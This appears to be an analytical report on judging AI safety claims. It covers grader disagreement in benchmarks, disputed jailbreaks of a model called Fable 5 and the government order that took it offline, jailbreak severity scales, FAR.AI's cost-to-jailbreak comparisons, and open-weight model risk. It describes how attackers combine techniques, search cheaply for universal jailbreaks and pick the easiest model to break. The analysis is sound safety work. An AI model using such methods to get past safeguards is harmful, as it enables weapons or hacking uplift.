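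Later research found that scores also depend on the grader. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used 13 open models and graded the answers to each of five popular benchmarks with all five benchmarks' grading methods. On one set of questions, the benchmark's own grader rated 97% of answers unsafe, while another benchmark's grader rated only about 12% of the same answers unsafe. Changing the grader generally affected the results more than changing the questions did, though Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this finding suggestive because the sample is small.

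Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared how the benchmarks ranked models within each category. The rankings agreed well on fraud (a correlation of 0.84) but poorly on hate, harassment and violence (0.39) and on privacy (0.29). The part of an overall safety score that covers offensive content may therefore be among the least reliable. Their comparison didn't cover biosecurity, but BioTIER has also given different results for the same model. Marshall and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B refused 47.1% of the high-risk questions, while Reflection AI reported 61.3%. The two evaluations used different AI judges, and one of Reflection AI's three was GPT-OSS-120B itself. Other differences in the set-up may also have contributed to the gap.

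### Mistakes in both directions

Developers cause confusion when they present a general refusal rate as evidence about weapons. xAI did this in 2025 when it reported that 0% of harmful requests were answered by default, although Grok 4 did not refuse direct requests about sarin. If xAI's test had included many such requests, and its graders had counted the answers as harmful, the default figure should have been above zero. If the test had included only a few, rounding could have hidden them, since four harmful answers in 1,000 round to 0%.

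If xAI kept its filters narrow on purpose, as Stein-Perlman allows, the sarin answers were outside what the filters were meant to block and don't show that they failed. This defence would be stronger if xAI had published what the filters covered, because readers would expect a filter against chemical weapons to cover a well-known nerve agent. The episode is also a poor guide to xAI's later models. In BioTIER's first run in 2026, Grok 4.20 refused 80.2% of the high-risk questions, more than any other non-Anthropic model, although its refusal rate fell to 68.0% in July.

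Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat any harmful answer as proof that the safeguards against catastrophe have failed. Across all the attacks that Franco ran on Fable 5, the judges confirmed 620 harmful answers, but only six were about cybersecurity. Most of the rest concerned matters such as insults, misinformation and bad advice. They are fair evidence that people can get Fable 5 to misbehave in everyday ways, which is a real problem at the scale of millions of users, but they provide very little evidence about whether it would help someone attack a power grid.

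Critics may also mistake textbook facts in a model's answers for safeguard failures when the developer deliberately allowed them, as Anthropic did in 2025.

A jailbreak that produces only insults can still be worth investigating, because the same technique might also work on questions about pathogens. Someone has to test it on those questions to find out, since refusal training may be the only safeguard against insults, while a separate classifier checks anything that looks like dangerous biology.

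## When a public jailbreak contradicts a safety claim

Outsiders often run such tests before the developer does, and they tend to post their findings before anyone has checked them. Often, a company launches a model and advertises its protections, somebody announces a jailbreak within hours or days, and the two sides argue about what it shows. This has happened since at least the launch of ChatGPT when, according to CNAS, one piece of added text could get the model to answer almost any forbidden question. In 2025, xAI faced such a dispute over Grok 4's answers about sarin, and Anthropic faced one over the Twitter thread about chemical weapons. Anthropic faced two more in June 2026, within days of launching Fable 5. The first stayed mostly on social media, but the second led to the model going offline worldwide.

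The first began shortly after the launch, when a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that Fable 5 was "liberated". SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots as proof and claimed to have got useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which works on nearly all language models, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. It also said that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

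Anthropic's point about where the answers came from is plausible. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so a screenshot of a Fable 5 conversation can contain text that Fable 5 didn't write. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards, but this evidence is weaker because a jailbreak that evades the classifiers might also evade the review.

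### Assertions and reproduced findings

Outsiders couldn't check Pliny's screenshots or Anthropic's reply, so both are assertions. A finding is stronger when someone other than its discoverer repeats it on the same model and records how often it works. Screenshots don't show failed attempts, so a jailbreaker who tried 500 times and posted the best five answers would have the same evidence as one who succeeded five times out of five. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* is more informative about Fable 5 because it counts both failed and successful attempts.

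Disputed claims can start to sound settled as people repeat them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated without qualification that users had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks, although this was still in dispute. When a single Fable 5 jailbreak made headlines, 0DIN, a bug-bounty company, announced that it already had eleven. That may well be true, but 0DIN is in the business of finding jailbreaks, and the number alone doesn't show whether the eleven unlocked help with hacking or something much milder.

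Jailbreakers have a good reason to withhold details, because publishing a working technique would give it to attackers. A lack of public proof therefore shouldn't count heavily against them. They can still share the technique privately with someone who will try to reproduce it.

### Four questions for any public jailbreak

Four questions help to establish what a reported jailbreak shows:

1. Did the developer's claim cover this behaviour?
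2. Was the output correct, and would it help someone do serious harm?
3. Could other available models or tools produce the same thing?
4. Does the technique generalise to other requests?

Only the first question bears directly on whether the developer said something false. The second and third are about uplift. The fourth is about how much else an attacker could get in the same way, and it is usually the hardest for outsiders to answer.

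Pliny's case does poorly on all four, mainly because evidence is lacking. Anthropic's cyber and biology classifiers aren't designed to stop psychological manipulation, so that part was probably outside the company's main claim, but real help with hacking would have been inside it. Nobody has publicly established that the answers were correct or that they went beyond what a search engine would find. Pliny's list of topics suggests that the technique generalises, but a jailbreak that gets general information on many topics may get nothing dangerous on any of them.

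For Grok 4, outsiders couldn't answer the first question because xAI hadn't published the scope of its filters. The fourth question hardly arises when a model answers direct requests. A developer that hasn't published the scope of its filters can always reply that a jailbreak was out of scope, so that reply deserves less weight.

### How Fable 5 went offline

The second dispute started with Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way to get information that the model's safeguards should have withheld. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent,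 and he did so the same day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models.

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. CNAS describes several of them as having jailbroken the model too, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. What the other companies told officials has not become public.

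The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a national security threat, and got no further details. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that people could do the same with other models. It kept the models online.

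The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before Anthropic could make either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. US export rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone by about 10 p.m.

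The order appears to have been meant to shut the models down. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised the letter effectively meant taking the models offline and called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### The government's reasons

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. According to the summary of his account in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic was "overly confident"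 and could have avoided the order by moving to fix the jailbreak or pausing access.

Some of this is persuasive. Amazon was a credible source, partly because it stood to lose money if the government restricted Anthropic's best product. Two months earlier, Anthropic had judged a similar model too dangerous for the public. An official who heard that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards, and couldn't tell within a day how far the technique reached, had some reason to want the model offline until that was known. An official told Axios that the government also ran its own tests.

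In response to the complaint that other models could do the same things, one official told Axios that the government didn't regard those models as national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar set by Mythos. The official was talking about what the underlying model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic was talking about what the Amazon researchers had actually got from it. Both could be right, and much of the dispute is about which matters more while nobody knows how much a jailbreak can unlock.

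Other parts of the government's case are harder to assess. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Such use would have made the matter far more urgent, but Semafor couldn't establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it. Anthropic also complained that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had provided only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak.

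The jailbreak may also have prompted the order without being its only cause. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it gave about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms firm they suspected of links to China. Anthropic was also in court with the government over a Pentagon contract, though Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the order.

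Officials then insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. No developer can supply these. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the US standards agency, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. The proof still leaves plenty of room for better safeguards, because a prompt that would bypass them may take years to find.

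### What the Amazon researchers had found

Amazon hasn't published its report, so the public knows it through people who have read it. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Simon Willison's Weblog (2026) quotes her telling The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report.

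According to Moussouris, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused one kind of request about this code but complied with another that defenders make every day. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into what she calls "scripts that test the patches". She concludes that there was no bypass and that the model behaved as it should.

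Anthropic's own account is less favourable to the company. On June 12 it wrote that the technique had identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. On June 30, in its post on the model's return, it added that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, and it called the technique a minor bypass. The code may be Moussouris's test scripts. Security teams write such demonstrations, known as proofs of concept, to understand a flaw and confirm that they have fixed it, but an attacker can use one as the start of a real attack. Amazon's concerns centred on Fable 5's ability to write proofs of concept, according to people familiar with those concerns cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

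Anthropic's claim partly covered this. In a list published in July, Anthropic includes fixing simple or already identified flaws among the uses its classifiers should allow. It places finding flaws that other models can find in a low-risk group, which the classifiers block only some of the time. But it also says that it blocks "the automatic generation of exploits", and a proof of concept comes close to that. Anthropic could fairly say that this one was not fully automatic because it required manual steps. Its position would have been stronger if it had published such a detailed list at the launch.

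The output seems to have been correct but not very harmful. An attacker gains little from a publicly known flaw, except against people who haven't installed the patch, and nothing from a flaw that exists only in the researchers' test code.

The evidence on the third question is the strongest. Anthropic found that many less capable models could spot the same flaws, among them GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Opus 4.8. All eight models it named could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself and had much to gain from the result. An open letter from security experts made the same point about other leading models, but the signatories hadn't read the report when Moussouris described the letter, so it adds little evidence about this finding.

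Whether the technique generalises is still unclear, and the government's worry was most reasonable on this point. Known and planted flaws are sensible test material because researchers can check the answers, but tests on them can't show whether the technique would let Fable 5 find flaws that only a Mythos-level model could find. We would expect eight weaker models to match Fable 5 on easy flaws whether or not the technique also worked on hard ones. Anthropic's statement that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities" describes only the reported tests. A more useful test would apply the technique to flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't, with the original classifiers switched on. If Fable 5 found none of them, Anthropic's description of the jailbreak as minor would be hard to dispute.

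### The repair and the return

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday, June 16, the talks were at an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, but that the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged its changes inadequate and asked for more. In its account of the repair, Anthropic leaves out this disagreement and says only that it worked closely with the government.

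On June 26, the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained on the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

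That figure applies to one known technique and doesn't show how the classifier handles others with the same aim. Attackers also rarely stop after one failure. If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 69 times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. Whether this matters depends on how useful the answer would be and whether Anthropic notices the failed attempts. Reports have also overstated the figure's official backing. Resilient Cyber wrote that CAISI had independently verified it, but Anthropic had written only that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and thought highly of them.

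The repair had a drawback, as Moussouris had predicted when she argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the behaviour without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking patches. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags innocent requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more. Its own list of uses that the classifiers shouldn't block includes secure coding and debugging. If the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from Haiku 4.5, the repair made Fable 5 less useful to defenders and hardly any safer. The repair makes more sense if the technique might have worked on harder flaws, which Anthropic denied, or if Anthropic had to make it to get the model back.

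### Anthropic's severity scale

Both sides lacked an agreed way to describe how bad the jailbreak was. After the return, Anthropic published a draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS), which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. It resembles the scores that security teams have long given to software flaws. An assessor works through it as follows:

1. Score the capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, where misuse would have severe consequences. If the score is zero, the assessor stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, or informational.
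2. Score the breadth, meaning how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
3. Score the ease of weaponization, meaning how little effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
4. Score the discoverability. A public technique gets full marks, as does one so easy to find that it might as well be public. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted person is keeping secret, can score zero.
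5. Add up the four scores and convert the total into a level: none, low, medium, high or critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.
6. Raise the level if the total seems to understate the danger. The assessor may not lower it.

The first score, capability gain, is easy to confuse with the third, ease of weaponization. Capability gain is about expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill in using language models. If only one attempt in ten produces a working exploit and only an expert can tell which, the capability gain is lower because the attacker still needs hacking expertise.

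The last step partly solves a problem with adding scores. A narrow, difficult and secret technique would get a low total even if it revealed a critical flaw in software that millions of people use. Anthropic gives nearly this example as a reason to raise the level.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports two examples from the draft scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a harmless demonstration of a database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0. Taken at face value, Pliny's post described something like the first example, but on Anthropic's account it was closer to the second, so the scale doesn't help much until somebody has established the facts.

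### CNAS's four axes, and both scales applied

CNAS had proposed its own four axes a few days earlier, while Fable 5 was still offline. Universality is whether a jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one domain, or many across several domains. Depth is whether it works for a single question, a longer conversation, or a long task the model carries out by itself. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, from things already available to severe harms otherwise out of reach. Diffusion is how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique.

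CNAS doesn't assign numbers or give a formula for combining them. It wants the government to match its response to the assessment. Responses range from having the developer patch the jailbreak, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off public access. An order that takes a model offline worldwide would be at the most severe end of this range.

The two scales give roughly the results below for the Amazon finding. These scores are this report's interpretation of the public evidence, and neither Anthropic nor CNAS assigned them.

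| Scale | Axis | Amazon finding | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS | Capability gain | Zero, if Anthropic's tests of other models are right | Uncertain for harder flaws |
| CJS | Breadth | Above zero, since it worked on several vulnerabilities | Uncertain how far above |
| CJS | Ease of weaponization | Middling: a simple request, then several manual steps | Uncertain |
| CJS | Discoverability | At or near full marks | Fairly certain |
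| CNAS | Universality | Several requests in one domain | Uncertain |
| CNAS | Depth | More than a single question, but with a person doing part of the work | Fairly certain |
| CNAS | Unlocks | Low, already available elsewhere | Uncertain for harder flaws |
| CNAS | Diffusion | Wide, since almost anyone could reproduce it | Fairly certain |

Discoverability and diffusion are the easiest to score. The technique was simple from the start, and on June 15 Fortune (2026) published its wording.

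The finding is CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale because the score for capability gain is zero and the assessor stops there. If the technique gave attackers even a small advantage on harder flaws, that score would be 1 and the other three scores would also count, including nearly full marks for discoverability. The final level could then be well above CJS-0. Anthropic and the government could therefore agree on almost everything in the table and still reach very different ratings because they disagree about one point of capability gain.

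CNAS's axes don't have this cutoff, because an assessor fills in all four whatever the first answer is. An official using them would have seen that the jailbreak was mild but very easy, and that it was unclear what else it might unlock. That seems to describe what people knew on June 12 more fairly, though the official would still have to decide how to respond.

Depth is also a useful addition. The UK AI Security Institute's jailbreak for Fable 5 worked on single questions within hours, but the testers needed days to extend it to agentic tasks. An assessor using CNAS's scale can record that difference under depth, while one using CJS would have to fit it into breadth or ease of weaponization.

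### Who does the scoring

Anthropic is drafting its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that have access to Mythos. Resilient Cyber objects that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will have the same credibility problem as software vendors grading their own flaws. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a security organisation that is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities, and its author discloses being a founding member of that project. The project's founders also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA, so moving the work there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

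The conflict of interest is most serious for capability gain. Capability gain can end the assessment by itself, and measuring it depends on comparisons that the developer is best placed to run. The developer also has the most reason to want those comparisons to show no gain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how this conflict already works without a scale. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests many leading models before release, and even he finds that developers dispute the severity of what he reports, decide on their own when to fix it and don't guarantee that they will act.

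CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variations, test it on models across the industry and assess its severity. This would have answered the most important open question about the Amazon technique. But the government had its own disputes with Anthropic in June 2026, and the NSA had reportedly wanted controls before there was any jailbreak to assess. Publishing the individual scores and the reasons for them, but not the technique, would let outsiders see where an assessor had been lenient or harsh.

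Resilient Cyber also objects that neither scale includes where the model is running, which affects how severe a jailbreak is. The same technique matters far more against a model that controls a company's servers than against a customer-service chatbot. Security teams have made a similar mistake with software flaws by fixing those with the highest scores first and paying too little attention to which ones attackers were using.

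Anthropic published its scale in July 2026, calling it an early draft, and doesn't seem to have published a finished version since. Anthropic has also opened a programme for researchers to submit Fable 5 jailbreaks, and has promised to start work on protective measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. The draft doesn't commit Anthropic or anyone else to a deadline for less severe jailbreaks.

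The scale also measures capability gain against what attackers can already use on the day of the assessment, which is why Anthropic's Log4Shell example drops to CJS-0 today. This makes sense for a single jailbreak, but a jailbreak rated critical today can become informational next year because rival models have caught up, even if nobody has improved a safeguard. Once several companies' models will all find the same serious flaw for anyone who asks in the right way, each company can correctly score the jailbreak of its own model at CJS-0.

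## One developer's safeguards and the risk from all available models

All of those scores could be correct and attackers could still get the exploit, because someone whom Fable 5 refuses can open an account with another company the same day. A developer can therefore truthfully report that its safeguards are hard to break while the attack goes ahead with a different model.

### The cheapest model that is capable enough

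An attacker needs a model that is good enough for the task and will generally prefer the one that is cheapest to break. If an attack requires capability *k*, the attacker's price is the lowest cost of breaking any available model with a capability of at least *k*. Take three invented models:

| Model | Capability, out of 10 | Cost to break |
|---|---|---|
| A, hosted | 9 | $50,000 |
| B, hosted | 7 | $2,000 |
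| C, open-weight | 5 | Close to zero |

An attack that needs a capability of 4 costs almost nothing, because C is good enough. One that needs 6 costs $2,000 with B, and one that needs 8 costs $50,000 because only A can do it. If A's developer makes its safeguards ten times as expensive to break, the first two attacks cost the same as before. The third now costs $500,000, so an attacker with a budget of $100,000 gives up. A's developer can honestly announce a tenfold improvement, but it affects only attacks that need the strongest model.

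If B's developer had instead raised the cost of misusing B to $200,000, the second attacker would have switched to A and paid $50,000. Strengthening one model therefore raises an attacker's costs only up to the cost of misusing the next cheapest model. The attacker would have had to pay the full $200,000 if A's developer had also raised the cost of misusing A to at least that much.

Real attackers don't have such a table. Many would start with the chatbot they already use, and some would give up or get caught before they found one that was easier to misuse. Experts can make do with a weaker model, so strong safeguards on the leading models probably do more to stop novices than to stop experts.

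### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI estimated the last column of such a table for real models in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, started with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and built software to combine them. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The full test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber). They first tried each combination on a small sample of requests, and it advanced only if it succeeded on at least half of those in a domain. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it eventually succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests.

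| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked in at least one domain on Grok 4.5, and nearly half did on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert mostly exploited weaknesses more fully after the random search had already exposed them. The two methods' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten model-domain pairs (two models, five domains). A developer could therefore have found most of its weak points with a cheap automated search.

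FAR.AI tested the four models under nearly identical conditions, though *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the conditions as identical. It tested Gemini two weeks before the others and with a lower limit on answer length. It also screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium reasoning setting and the other two at a high one. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference in settings put Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models that resisted jailbreaking, at a disadvantage.

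FAR.AI overstated one result in its announcement, writing that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. The technical report's figure is for a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain. In biology, the expert's combinations produced no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, compared with ten for Grok 4.3. Biology was also an exception for Gemini, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to an interview with Gleave.

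The zero in that exception doesn't establish that xAI's biology protection was strong. When people checked 600 of the AI graders' verdicts, they found that the graders had missed about a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. If the graders missed a third at random, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count. The misses can't have been that uniform, since the same method found ten biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, so xAI probably did improve its protection. Across all domains, the graders missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes, so the totals in the table are more likely too low than too high.

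The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also cover only what a low-effort attacker could do with fixed attacks. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. That helps explain why FAR.AI could not break GPT-5.6 when the UK AI Security Institute's specialists did so repeatedly. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

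FAR.AI estimated how much each model costs to break, but it didn't measure whether the broken models' answers were accurate or gave an attacker any uplift. That is the largest gap for an argument about total risk. Grok 4.5 may have been the attacker's best choice for many attacks in July, but its low cost to break doesn't mean it was capable enough for all of them.

The ranking may also be out of date. In July, F5 Labs (2026), part of a company that sells security products, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25, against 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. In a later edition of its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third with 93.31. F5 Labs uses a different method, so its scores can't be used to update FAR.AI's prices, but such a large jump suggests xAI's safeguards improved a good deal within months.

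### A minimum standard for safeguards

FAR.AI published the ranking together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, a developer should have reasonable, state-of-the-art protection, so that attackers cannot reliably use any known or easily discovered attack of the types FAR.AI tested to get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or hacking. The standard requires only defences that other developers have publicly described and already use in their products, including independent filters on requests and answers, and monitors that check a model's reasoning or internal activations.

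Failing the standard means that people can break a model with attacks that competitors already block, so its developer can't easily excuse the failure by saying the problem is unsolved. Anthropic and OpenAI spent more than a year refining their layered defences, but a developer starting now can copy much of what they learned. Passing the standard doesn't certify a model as secure. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

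Readers would also learn more from a common standard than from claims such as OpenAI's "our most robust yet", because the standard compares a model with what the industry has shown to be possible. The main danger is that developers will train against the listed techniques and pass without making their models much harder to attack. FAR.AI has kept some of its attacks private and plans to revise the standard, which should help. The standard will be much harder to apply to open-weight models, because most of the recommended defences run on the developer's computers.

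### Open-weight models

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model, blocked every harmful request when FAR.AI asked directly. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, then tried three jailbreaks, which succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. The jailbreaks took an attacker about 15, 45 and 150 minutes. Someone had already posted the quickest one on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

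This DeepSeek model would have scored perfectly on a benchmark of direct requests. Struppek and colleagues tested it through DeepSeek's hosted service, where the company could add filters, but it can't add them to copies that people have downloaded.

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples), which can make it vulnerable too. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reported this vulnerability in the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for fine-tuning, despite the companies' restrictions on training data. But a company can close a fine-tuning service when it discovers a problem.

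For the hardest attacks, the risk depends mainly on how far open models are behind the strongest closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On short tasks that each test a particular skill, the best open model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used only a few simulated networks. Neither comparison covers biology.

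Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gives a similar figure for October 2026. GLM-5.3, the leading open model by then, scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI uses its own index, so this doesn't mean the gap had widened since the summer. For general ability, it found an average lag of four months between January and May.

Open models are also often cheaper to run. The institute estimated that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not get as far. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers, who asked again when DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused a task.

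These models can already carry out some serious attacks. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who wants that kind of exploit has little reason to spend days trying to bypass Fable 5's classifiers, and making those classifiers twice as strong would not change the attacker's plans.

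Open release also benefits defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave thinks open models could become much safer if developers removed dangerous material from the training data. That would be harder for hacking than for weapons, because much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming skill.

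### "No worse than what is already available"

If attackers can already get equivalent help elsewhere, a developer can argue that its own release adds little risk. This is a marginal-risk argument, which covers only the risk that one more model adds, not the total risk from all available models. Anthropic made a version of this argument as part of its defence of Fable 5 in June 2026.

The argument is sound when the alternative is equally capable, equally easy to get and likely to remain available. An open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded meets the last condition. A hosted model with weak safeguards might not, because its developer could fix them next week. Grok 4.5 would have been a poor baseline in July if xAI was about to strengthen the model's safeguards.

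The alternative also has to match the new model at its best. Weaker models could reproduce the results that Amazon researchers got with Fable 5, but those tests used easy flaws. A developer that advertises its model as the most capable in the world can't also claim that the model gives attackers nothing new, unless it is confident that its safeguards will stop them from using its extra capabilities.

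Three leading developers have written some version of the argument into their safety frameworks.

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a competitor has released a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this provision when it appeared in April 2025. Under a less noticed passage, OpenAI's internal safety group is to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. That passage doesn't separately require OpenAI to announce that a competitor's conduct affected the result. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that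 the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and it applied the framework to Astra in August.

In 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its safety measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. This statement used to appear in the opening passage of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. It is not in that passage in version 3.1, published in April 2026, so Google has either moved it or dropped it.

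The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not simply permit the company to do less when others do less. It keeps the 2025 protections as a minimum, but says of the stricter industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If Anthropic thinks the industry's total risk is high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to continue, it must explain how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

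Anthropic's policy can also raise its standards. If every competitor whose models can automate AI research has strong protection, Anthropic will delay its own such models until their protection is as strong. If one competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match the result, but it won't necessarily delay a release.

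### How correct arguments can lower the common standard

Suppose the expected harm from some kind of attack is 10 units when every capable model is well protected, and 100 when at least one is not. Two companies each offer a capable model with weak safeguards. Each can correctly calculate that fixing or withdrawing its own model would not reduce the harm, because attackers would use the other company's model. By this accounting, neither company adds any harm, even though their two models together add 90 units.

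The first company to release such a model can't use the argument, since its release raises the harm from 10 to 100, but every later company can. Once several companies have released similar models, even the first can point to the others and say that withdrawing its own would be useless.

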